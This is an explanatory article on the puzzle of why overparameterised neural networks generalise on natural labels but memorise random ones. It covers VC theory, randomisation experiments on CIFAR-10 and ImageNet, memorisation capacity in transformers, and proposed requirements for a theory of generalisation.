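# Explaining why neural networks generalise on natural labels but memorise random ones

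## Background: training error, test error and capacity

Neural networks are computer programs that learn tasks, such as recognising photographs, from examples instead of hand-written rules. A network that has fitted its training examples exactly will often classify new examples well too. The same network, trained with the same settings, can also fit examples with randomly assigned labels, but it then does no better than guessing on new examples. Machine learning theorists have not yet settled why training on real labels yields useful predictions when the network can memorise any labels.

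### Classification and its errors

In supervised classification, a learning algorithm receives inputs paired with labels and returns a rule for labelling new inputs. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for this task, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). There are 6,000 images in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The algorithm receives each image as a list of 3,072 numbers, one per pixel for each of three colour channels. The training set holds 50,000 of the images. The other 10,000, with 1,000 from each class, form the test set, which the algorithm does not use during training.

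Natural labels are the ones that come with the photographs, such as "cat" for a picture of a cat. Random labels are assigned by chance, regardless of the image, so a picture of a cat may be labelled "truck".

A classifier is any function from images to labels. Its training error is the fraction of training images that it mislabels. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh image from the same source. Researchers can't compute the true error because they don't have the whole distribution of possible images, so they estimate it by the test error, the fraction of test images that the classifier mislabels. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows that with 10,000 test images the test error falls within about one percentage point of the true error 95 per cent of the time, provided that the test images were not used to choose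 the classifier.

The generalisation gap is the difference between a classifier's error on new data and its error on its training data. When the training error is zero, the gap equals the error on new data.

These definitions assume that training images and new images are drawn independently from one distribution. That is a substantial assumption, but Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the puzzle about neural networks arises even when it holds perfectly.

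Training error alone is poor evidence of learning. A program that stores every training image and its label in a table has a training error of zero, because it can look up each label. It can only guess the label of a new image, and with ten equally common classes a guess is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

### Networks, model classes and training

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each unit in a layer forms a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights in these sums but doesn't change the arrangement of the layers, called the architecture. Each setting of the weights gives one classifier, and an architecture's model class is the set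 of classifiers given by all possible settings.

Training usually means stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm starts from random weights and uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's scores fit the given labels. At each step it takes one training example, or a small batch, and calculates the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little the opposite way:

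$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

Here $w_t$ denotes the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ the gradient and $\eta_t$ the step size. The algorithm goes through the training set many times to lower the loss on it. It does not use new images, so a low error on them needs a separate explanation.

### The classical account

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a low training error justifies confidence in a low true error. Its classical answer, which goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1960s and 1970s, depends on the capacity of a model class, which is the number of different labellings of a set of inputs that the class can fit.

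Straight lines that divide a plane into two sides have low capacity. Three points that are not on a single line can be given two labels in eight ways, and lines can produce all eight. No arrangement of four points lets lines produce all sixteen labellings. The VC dimension of a class (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way, so for lines in the plane it is three. Capacity often grows with the number of adjustable parameters, but a family of sine waves with a single adjustable frequency has infinite VC dimension, because a wave of the right frequency can match any pattern of labels on suitably placed points, however many there are.

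Why capacity should matter at all becomes clear from the order of events. For one classifier fixed in advance, the training set would serve as well as a test set, and the training error would be a fair estimate of the true error. But as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses, a learning algorithm chooses its classifier after seeing the sample, and so uses the same data both to select and to assess. Among many candidates, a few will look good by luck, and an algorithm that searches for a low training error is likely to find them. The classical remedy is a guarantee that covers all candidates together, known as uniform convergence:

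$$\Pr_S\Big[\,|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } h \in \mathcal{H}\,\Big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

In this formula, $S$ is the randomly drawn training set, $\mathcal{H}$ is the model class, $L_S(h)$ is the training error of a classifier $h$, and $L_D(h)$ is its true error. The formula means that, except with a small probability $\delta$, training error and true error are within $\epsilon$ of each other for all classifiers in the class at once. The guarantee therefore holds for whichever classifier the algorithm picks.

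For a finite class the proof takes two steps. By a standard inequality due to Hoeffding, the chance that one fixed classifier's training error on $n$ examples misses its true error by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. The chance that at least one of $|\mathcal{H}|$ classifiers misses by that much is at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ times as large. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving gives

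$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a class of one million classifiers, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a $\delta$ of one per cent, $\epsilon$ is about 1.4 percentage points. $\epsilon$ depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so it stays small even with a million candidates.

If the labels are random, every classifier has a true error of 90 per cent, and with 99 per cent probability all million of them will have a training error above 88 per cent. A class this small therefore cannot fit random labels. If one of its classifiers reaches a training error of 5 per cent on the natural labels, luck is not a credible explanation. The classifier has found a pattern that holds for new images, and its true error is at most about 6.4 per cent. The textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* compares this reasoning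 with Karl Popper's criterion of falsifiability, by which we learn nothing from a theory's fit to our observations if it could have fitted any others.

Infinite classes, such as all lines in a plane, require a refined argument that counts distinct labellings instead of classifiers. For problems with two labels, this leads to the result that a class has the uniform convergence property for every data distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The guarantee requires fewer examples when capacity is lower.

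A class with very low capacity may contain no good classifier. Classical practice therefore sought a class with enough capacity to express the pattern but not enough to fit noise. Practitioners who wanted a high-capacity class used regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, to favour simpler classifiers even if they fit the training data less closely.

### Overparameterisation and interpolation

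Modern networks are far outside the range where this account applies. They are typically overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained one network on CIFAR-10 that has 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for each training image. Such networks commonly interpolate, which means they fit every training example exactly, including any with a wrong label.

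Very modest networks already have this power. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels whatever on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set that comes to 103,072 weights. The construction is short:

1. Choose a direction in the space of images along which no two training images share a position, and sort the images by position. This takes $d$ weights.
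2. Give the network one hidden unit per image, with a threshold just below that image's position. The unit outputs zero for all earlier images. This takes $n$ weights.
3. Go along the line and choose the output weights one at a time. Each image switches on exactly one new unit, so the weight on that unit can supply whatever value the image requires without disturbing the images before it. This takes another $n$ weights.

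Uniform convergence gives no useful guarantee for a class with this power. Under random labels, the class always contains a classifier with a training error of zero and a true error of 90 per cent, so $\epsilon$ must be at least 0.9. The problem remains with natural labels, because the class still contains bad classifiers that fit them. By the same theorem, a two-layer network with 123,072 weights has a setting of those weights that labels all 50,000 training images correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly. Training may never reach that setting, but a guarantee for every member of the class has to cover it.

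Counting classifiers also fails to give a useful bound. If each of the 1,649,402 weights in the network above takes up 32 bits, the class is finite and the formula for $\epsilon$ applies. It gives a value of about 19, meaning that the true error exceeds the training error by at most 1,900 percentage points. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Making the bound useful by adding data would take vastly more images than the 50,000 from which such networks learn.

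None of this refutes the theorems of classical theory, because their conditions are not met. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio, 2017) explains that the upper bounds imply a small generalisation gap when capacity is small, but do not imply a large gap when capacity is large. Other theorems show only that some distribution exists on which high capacity leads to failure, and photographs of cats and ships need not follow such a distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly distinguish generalising from having a guarantee of it. Low capacity is necessary for a guarantee that holds for every distribution, but a model can generalise on a particular distribution without any guarantee.

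The nearest-neighbour rule shows that a method can interpolate its training data and still generalise. It stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the most similar stored one. Its training error is always zero, on natural and random labels alike. Yet under suitable conditions, its error on new data approaches the best achievable as the training set grows, according to the chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. The rule works where similar inputs tend to have the same label, and choosing a similarity measure means making an assumption about which inputs those are. This assumption is an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a method choose one model over another that fits the training data equally well. A neural network must have an inductive bias too, since countless settings of its weights fit the training data perfectly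 and training returns one of them. But nobody wrote this bias down as a rule, and it is much harder to infer from the architecture and training algorithm than the nearest-neighbour rule's bias is from its similarity measure.

### The puzzle

The theorem about $2n + d$ weights shows that a memorising network exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels, without changing the settings, and found that the networks fitted them. The set of classifiers that training can reach is therefore rich enough to memorise. This rules out one defence of the classical account, which is that training reaches only a small and simple part of the model class, and that the classical argument, applied to that part, predicts good performance on new images.

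| Labels used in training | Training error | Test error | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | low | low | small |
| Random | low | chance level (about 90 per cent with ten classes) | large |

A random label carries no information about the labels of other images, so no method can do better than chance on test images, however much training data it has. This explains the high test error on random labels, which is not evidence of a defect in neural networks.

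The low test error on natural labels needs explaining. A network could reach zero training error either by memorising the 50,000 natural labels or by learning to recognise cats and the other classes. The training procedure lowers the training loss without access to new images, so nothing in its stated objective favours recognition over memorisation, and the experiment with random labels shows that memorising was feasible. Yet training on natural labels reliably produces a network that classifies most new images correctly.

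The architecture, number of weights, training algorithm and images are the same whether the labels are natural or random. We would predict the same gap for both from these alone, and would be wrong about at least one. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore pose the open problem of tightly characterising the generalisation gap of deep networks in a way that yields insight and distinguishes images with natural labels from images with random ones.

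## Experiments that replace real labels with random ones

Zhang and colleagues took the idea for their experiment from randomisation tests in statistics. In these tests, a statistician measures a suspected relationship in the data, shuffles the data to remove any relationship, and measures again. If the value hardly changes, the original value was not evidence of a relationship. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on natural labels, then trained the same networks from scratch on randomised data and compared the results.

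### Conditions, networks and settings

They used six versions of the data:

- natural labels, with the dataset left as it was
- partly corrupted labels, where each image has a fixed probability of receiving a randomly chosen class in place of its own
- random labels, where every image receives a randomly chosen class
- shuffled pixels, where one random rearrangement of pixel positions applies to every training and test image
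- random pixels, where each image has its own rearrangement
- Gaussian noise, where random numbers with the same mean and variance as the original images replace the pixels

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way keeps the relation between image and label, though in scrambled form. Shuffling each image differently destroys its shapes, and replacing the pixels with Gaussian noise removes all of the image's content.

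Zhang et al. (2017) trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Both are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They also trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. For a larger test, they trained the full Inception V3 network on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes.

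All settings, including the step-size schedule, stayed the same when natural labels were replaced with random ones. Each image kept the same random label throughout training, since otherwise there would have been nothing to memorise. Regularisers were off except in the runs that tested them.

### Results

All the CIFAR-10 networks trained without regularisers reached 100 per cent training accuracy on natural labels. The table gives their other results as percentages. One version of Inception lacks batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training.

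| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, natural labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

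On ImageNet with random labels, Inception V3 reached a training accuracy of 95.20 per cent and a test accuracy of 0.11 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust any settings for the random labels, and thought some tuning might well bring the training accuracy to 100 per cent.

With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly, and the total training time grew only by a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues had expected training to fail or slow down badly. Networks also fitted the random pixels and the Gaussian noise, and the loss began to fall sooner on these than on photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images differ more from one another than photographs of cats do, so networks can more easily give them unrelated labels.

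The networks fitted the training set perfectly whatever share of the labels was corrupted. Their test error rose steadily with that share and reached 90 per cent only when all labels were random. A network trained on a mixture therefore learns what it can from the correct labels and memorises the wrong ones, so an explanation has to allow for both in the same network.

### What follows from the comparison

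Anything that is the same in both runs, such as the architecture or the number of weights, cannot explain why only one of the networks generalises. The ability to fit the training set cannot explain it either, because both networks have it. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, conclude that we may learn "nothing at all" about a network's performance on new data from its training performance. The same test counts against several established measures of complexity.

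Fitting ability also fails to explain why some networks trained on natural labels generalise better than others. The small Inception network and the network with one hidden layer both fit the natural labels perfectly and the random ones almost perfectly, yet their test accuracies on natural labels differ by 35 percentage points. Architecture evidently has a large effect on generalisation that isn't explained by how much a network can memorise.

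Gradient descent can find weights with a low training loss even when the labels are random, so whatever makes this optimisation easy can't be the whole reason why networks generalise. In the later version of their paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) use "effective capacity" to mean the size of the set of models that a training procedure can reach. They trained networks on random labels to gauge it.

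The design is much less informative about what natural labels have that random ones lack. Random relabelling removes every regularity in the labels at once, so similar images no longer share a class and no simple rule connects pixels to labels. Any of these regularities could explain why networks generalise on natural labels, and the experiment can't show which one does. A quantity that differs between the runs, such as training time, is not necessarily a cause of generalisation either. It may be another effect of the same regularities.

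By 2021 the experiment had prompted a large literature. But according to *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary published with the update, researchers still had no conclusive explanation for why overfitting does not happen.

### Tests of regularisers

If the usual regularisers prevented memorisation, a network trained with them would have a lower effective capacity than the experiment suggests. Zhang and colleagues tested three regularisers. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the images, such as cropped or flipped ones. Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training.

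They first trained on natural labels with the regularisers on and off. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Regularisers in use | Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Inception V3, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.75 | 59.80 |
| Weight decay only | 86.03 | 67.18 |
| Data augmentation only | 89.31 | 72.95 |
| All (including dropout on ImageNet) | 89.05 | 77.84 |

On ImageNet, a network trained without any of these aids still picks the right class out of 1,000 for 59.80 per cent of new images, so it is already generalising. The aids add 18 percentage points, which is a large gain. Stopping the training early, at the best point, would have raised accuracy from 59.80 to 63.16 per cent, but early stopping brought no benefit on CIFAR-10.

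They then trained on random labels with regularisers. With weight decay, the small Inception network and the network with three hidden layers still reached 100 per cent training accuracy, and the network with one hidden layer reached 99.21. On ImageNet, Inception V3 reached 91.18 per cent with both dropout and weight decay. Networks trained with data augmentation also memorised the labels, reaching training accuracies above 99 per cent on CIFAR-10, but these runs needed more epochs (passes through the training set) and a different decay factor.

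Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is neither necessary for generalisation nor sufficient to ensure a small gap between training and test error. Their one exception is AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay. Weight decay blocked memorisation in that case, but it does not explain AlexNet's success on natural labels, where test accuracy was 77.36 per cent with weight decay and 76.07 per cent without it.

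In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measured memorisation in networks that were learning natural labels. They gave every training image a random label as well as its real one, and attached an extra layer to predict the random label from the network's internal features. Only the extra layer was trained on the random labels. In a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, trained on ImageNet, one such layer predicted about 70 per cent of the random labels correctly by the end of training. The layer failed when they attached it to a network with untrained weights. So a network that was trained only on natural labels and could classify new images had also encoded a good deal about individual training images.

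In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, dropout and weight decay both lowered this score. Becker and colleagues then added a penalty that directly targeted memorisation, which reduced the score to chance. On ImageNet the penalty raised test accuracy by up to 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5 per cent, but on CIFAR-100 even a small penalty lowered it. This suggests that memorisation is not simply the opposite of generalisation, because suppressing it should then have helped on both datasets.

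### The algebra of the construction

In symbols, the two-layer network that can fit any labels on $n$ images with $2n + d$ weights computes

$$c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max\{\langle a, z\rangle - b_j,\ 0\}$$

where $a$ is the chosen direction, $b_j$ are the thresholds and $w_j$ the output weights. Write $x_i = \langle a, z_i\rangle$ for the position of image $z_i$ on the line, and choose thresholds so that $b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n$. Fitting the labels $y$ then means solving $Aw = y$, where the matrix $A$ has entries $A_{ij} = \max\{x_i - b_j, 0\}$. All entries above the diagonal are zero and all entries on it are positive, so $A$ is invertible and there is a solution for every $y$.

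The construction uses the labels $y$ only in the last step. The direction and the thresholds depend on the images alone, so the construction works the same way for natural and random labels. It also gives no reason to expect good predictions on images between the training ones, since the network uses only one number computed from each image.

An earlier construction needed a number of weights proportional to $d \times n$, which is about 150 million for CIFAR-10. Takumi Kajitsuka and Issei Sato proved in 2025 that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can memorise one label for each of $n$ sequences with about $\sqrt{n}$ weights, up to logarithmic factors. This is far fewer than $2n + d$. Since $n$ arbitrary two-way labels contain $n$ bits of information, each weight must then hold roughly $\sqrt{n}$ bits, far more precision than practical training uses.

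Proofs that a solution exists don't show which of the many solutions training will find. Zhang and colleagues answer this question for linear models, which predict with a single weighted sum. If there are at least as many weights as examples, infinitely many settings of the weights typically fit the data exactly. Stochastic gradient descent that starts from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Only one exact fit has that form, and it is the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.

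They computed solutions of this kind with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two images are. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the test error was 1.2 per cent without any regulariser. Like the nearest-neighbour rule, this method fits the training data exactly and still generalises. But a small norm does not explain its success well. When they preprocessed the digits with a standard image filter, the test error halved to 0.6 per cent while the norm rose from about 220 to 390. The comparison is loose because the two norms are for different representations of the images.

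### A rerun with many networks

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with sets of 20 convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks made similar predictions for new images when trained on natural labels. When they were trained on one shared set of random labels, they agreed on the training images but made conflicting, and increasingly confident, predictions for new ones. Agreement on new images therefore distinguishes the two cases, but it is probably more a consequence of generalisation than a cause, because two networks that each classify 80 per cent of new images correctly must agree on at least 60 per cent of them.

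The curve they fitted to their results implies that a network needs about 12 passes through the full training set to reach 95 per cent training accuracy on natural labels, and about 36 on random ones. Narrow networks could often fit natural labels but not random ones, so fitting random labels can require a larger network.

Even with random labels, each image needed fewer passes when the training set was larger. This is odd if memorising means storing each image separately, because one random label carries no information about another. Attri and Guth ran each configuration only once and did not identify the mechanism.

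### Language models trained on random data

Researchers have adapted the randomisation test to measure how much language models can memorise. Random data suit this because their information content is known exactly and no general rule can predict them. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-type transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens, the units of text such models process. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contains 704 bits. The better a model predicts a sequence, the fewer bits are needed to encode it, and they counted the bits saved as memorised.

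The number of memorised bits grew with the dataset up to a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights memorised about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the solutions that memorise more.

Other measurements are lower. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) reports 0.5 to 1 bit per weight for random binary sequences. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.0 to 2.2 bits per weight for all but the smallest sets of random facts. The studies differ in their data, training and criteria for memorisation, so there is no single figure for a transformer's capacity.

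Basareh and colleagues also dispute that capacity is proportional to size. In their experiments, the width a model needed grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. But this result excludes the table in which the model stores a list of numbers for each name, which held 99 per cent of the weights in their largest experiment. When the table is included, capacity per weight levels off, so capacity is close to proportional to size.

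Their results on structured facts, such as symmetric relations, where one fact implies another, are more relevant to comparing natural and random labels. Models needed less width for structured facts than for random ones, but only after an extensive search for good training settings. When the search covered just the learning rate (the step size) and the batch size, the difference disappeared. An experiment that finds no difference between structured and random data may therefore have been poorly tuned.

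Nguyen and colleagues found that transformers memorise random sequences faster after training on other random sequences. When they switched a trained model to a fresh set, its accuracy dropped to chance but then rose much faster than it had the first time. Their largest one-layer model learned some new sequences after seeing them once. The attention layers, which pass information between positions in a sequence, had learned a way of identifying sequences that also worked on new ones. Networks can therefore learn something reusable from random data as well as from natural data.

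The small Inception network generalised from the natural labels of CIFAR-10 even though it had room to memorise them all, as its perfect fit to random labels shows. The 50,000 labels contain about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each of the network's weights. This result does not fit the hypothesis, suggested by capacity measurements, that models generalise when they run out of room to memorise. Morris and colleagues found some support for that hypothesis in real text, where performance on new text began to improve once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity.

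Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the hypothesis directly on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. They used random labels to measure the capacity of small transformers, which was about 0.785 bits per weight, and then trained such models on half of all the division problems for a given prime number. Many models with more than enough capacity to memorise the training problems generalised to the others without delay. Larger models fitted the training problems first and generalised later. The delay appeared at roughly the model size where memorising an equal amount of random data became as fast as learning to divide, although the predicted size was consistently somewhat off. At least for this task, the relative speed of memorising and learning the rule predicted delayed generalisation better than capacity did.

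## What a theory would have to show

Most proposed explanations of generalisation centre on one quantity, such as the size of a network's weights or the number of bits needed to describe the network. Under these proposals, the quantity should be small after training on natural labels and large after training on random ones, and a network with a small value should do well on new data. Such a proposal can appear to succeed without explaining anything, and each requirement below rules out one way this can happen.

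### Seven requirements

1. The quantity must depend on the labels. Some well-established quantities do not. The Rademacher complexity of a model class measures how closely its best classifier can match random labels, averaged over many random labellings. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be close to its maximum of 1 for networks that can fit any labels, and it has the same value when the labels are natural. Uniform stability, which limits how much a change to one training example can alter the trained model's losses, is a property of the training algorithm alone. Theorems that use these quantities are correct, but they can't separate a network that generalises from one that has memorised.

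2. There must be a proven link between the quantity and error on new data. Without one, the quantity may differ between the two cases for an irrelevant reason. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that once a network fits its training data, further training with the standard loss drives the weights towards infinity. Their size then mostly shows how long training went on. Random labels take longer to fit, so the weights could be larger for that reason alone.

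3. The value on natural labels must be small enough to be informative. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, argue that an explanation logically requires bounds that are not vacuous. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, is more lenient. Proofs tend to be careless about constant factors, so it may be more reasonable to ask that a bound rise and fall with the actual generalisation gap. But a vacuous bound that does so guarantees nothing. It is a correlation, and needs testing like any other.

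4. The predicted error must fall as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, ask that it fall at the same rate as the actual error. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST training sets of different sizes $n$. The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while two well-known bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. A check at a single training set size would not have revealed this.

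5. The result must apply to the network that training actually produces. Many proofs concern an altered network instead. The bounds in Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, hold for a compressed copy of the trained network, and those of Dziugaite and Roy for a network that adds fresh random noise to its weights at every prediction. These are real results, but the original network could in principle have a higher error than its altered copy.

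6. Theorists must be able to obtain the quantity without measuring test error. Test error itself meets all five requirements above, but it is the very thing that needs explaining.

7. There must be a reason why natural data make the quantity small. Otherwise the question "why is the error low?" merely becomes "why is the complexity low?". Neyshabur and colleagues divide the answer into two parts: training must favour networks of low complexity, and such networks must be able to capture real data. A theorem in Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, also suggests that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. For overparameterised models, any bound computed only from the training set, the trained classifier and the model class is loose for a large share of the possible combinations of algorithm and data distribution. Which property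 of natural data matters is still an open question.

### Why natural labels are the hard half

A theory has to give a large value on random labels and a small one on natural labels. These tasks are far from equally difficult. Suppose that a theorem provides a bound $B(S)$, calculated from the training set $S$, such that for every data distribution $D$

$$\Pr_S\big[\,L_D(h_S) \le B(S)\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

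where $h_S$ is the trained network and $L_D(h_S)$ its true error. On random labels with ten classes the true error is 0.9, so the bound must be at least that large, except with probability $\delta$. This follows from the validity of the theorem, whatever quantity the bound uses. Even the useless bound $B(S) = 1$ passes the test on random labels.

Dziugaite and Roy calculated bounds on test error for both natural and random labels. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 600 units to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. On natural labels their bound was 16.1 per cent, compared with a measured test error of 3.4 per cent for the noisy version of the network. On random labels the complexity term alone was 135 per cent. Any valid bound for random labels had to be at least 50 per cent, because predicting a random label from two classes is a guess that is wrong half the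 time, so the informative result is the bound for natural labels.

Explanations based on description length have the same asymmetry. Suppose we fix a code for describing classifiers before drawing the random labels. Fewer than $2^K$ descriptions are shorter than $K$ bits, and each has a $10^{-50{,}000}$ chance of matching the labels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The chance that any of them matches is negligible unless $K$ is close to 166,000, the number of bits in the labels. A network that has memorised the labels therefore almost certainly has no description much shorter than they are. Zhou and colleagues prove a more general limit on how far a model that tends to overfit can be compressed. These results already imply that memorising networks compress badly, but only experiments can establish that networks trained on natural labels compress well.

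This argument requires a theorem that covers random labels. A theorem that assumes, say, that similar images usually share a label doesn't apply to random labels.

A measure that merely correlates with test error could be small even for a network that has memorised, so researchers have to check it on both natural and random labels. Neyshabur and colleagues did this with VGG, a convolutional network, which they trained to zero training error on subsets of CIFAR-10 of increasing size. They compared four measures of weight size, each adjusted for the margin, which is how far the score for the correct class exceeds the highest score for any other. They expected complexity to grow almost in proportion to the number of examples on random labels, because each new label takes up more capacity, and much more slowly on natural labels. All four measures were higher on random labels, and the difference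 widened with more examples. This is only modest support for the measures, since training time also differs between the two cases.

### Certifying, predicting and explaining

Researchers want a theory of generalisation to certify a network, which means guaranteeing that its error is below some level. They also want it to predict the error, either by estimating it accurately or at least by ranking the network correctly against others, and to explain why training led to a low error.

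Held-out data, such as a test set, work very well for certifying and predicting how well a network generalises. The small Inception network had a test error of 14.25 per cent on natural labels, so by Hoeffding's inequality we can be 99 per cent confident that its true error is at most about 15.8 per cent. Test error also perfectly separates networks trained on natural labels from those trained on random ones.

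A test-set bound shows only that the network does well on unseen images because it did well on other unseen images. Nagarajan asks how training could produce a network that does well on data it never saw. Gastpar and colleagues contrast validation, which measures performance after the fact, with a theory that predicts how learning algorithms behave under many conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) calls a test-set bound "essentially silent" when viewed as a theory.

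A bound can also rely on held-out data less visibly. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the complexity term measures how far the trained network departs from a prior, a weighting over possible networks. Some researchers tighten the bound by using part of the training set to choose the prior. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) obtained a bound of 16.6 per cent for CIFAR-10 with such a prior and 58.2 per cent with a prior chosen without any data. But they got a guarantee comparable to the tighter bound by testing the prior alone on the remaining training examples. They conclude that the weaker, data-free bound is more useful for understanding generalisation.

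Researchers can predict a network's test error even without labelled test data. Nagarajan trained pairs of networks and counted how often they disagreed about new images. For networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with different data and different random starts, the average disagreement was 34.8 per cent and the average test error was 33.6 per cent. Disagreement and test error are provably equal, on average over pairs, if the networks are well calibrated as a group, so that, for example, when 70 per cent of them vote for a class, that class is correct 70 per cent of the time. Nagarajan leaves open when trained networks have this property, so the method predicts the error but doesn't explain why it is low.

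It is less clear how much an explanation may assume about the data. Nagarajan first proposes that whoever explains generalisation should have no more information than the learner had. This rules out using held-out labels, but also many mathematical analyses that assume a known data distribution. Nagarajan later questions the rule, because a learner may succeed partly through luck if the distribution happens to suit it. An explanation may then cite the favourable distribution, but that is not enough if the learner had to discover the favourable property from its sample. If the images in each class form tight clusters, for instance, we still need to know how training found those clusters from a limited number of examples. The sixth requirement therefore forbids measuring test error but allows theorists to use other knowledge of the data.

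### Published lists of requirements

*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) lists seven criteria for predictions of generalisation error. The predicted error should vary correctly with data complexity, training set size, architecture and optimisation algorithm, and it should be close to the true error, efficient to compute and rigorous. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven aims for "learning mechanics", its name for a theory of training modelled on physics. The theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble, meaning explicit about where it fails.

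The table compares four lists with the requirements above. "Assumed" means the list is about bounds or measures that have the property by definition.

| Requirement | Neyshabur and colleagues | Valle-Pérez and Louis | Nagarajan and Kolter | Simon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the labels | yes | yes | yes | not listed |
| Proven link to error | yes | yes | assumed | not listed |
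| Informative on natural labels | in relative terms | yes | yes | yes |
| Falls with more training data | in part | yes | yes | not listed |
| Applies to the trained network | yes | not listed | yes | not listed |
| No measurement of test error | assumed | assumed | assumed | in part |
| Reason why natural data make it small | in part | not listed | not listed | in part |

The three earlier lists also require a theory to explain how a network's size or architecture affects generalisation. Larger networks often generalise better, contrary to what one would expect from counting their weights. This matters for explaining why one network does better than another on natural labels, but it is not among the seven requirements because the architecture is the same whether the labels are natural or random.

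The reason natural data make the quantity small gets the least attention. The closest Simon and colleagues come to addressing it is their demand that a theory eventually derive its interim assumptions about weights and performance from first principles.

### Whether an explanation needs a theorem

Classical theory proves that a simple class of models generalises. Many recent accounts instead describe an individual network as simple because it has small weights or a short description, and then appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these accounts lack a theorem linking this kind of simplicity to generalisation, and that they rely on a substantial, unstated assumption about the world.

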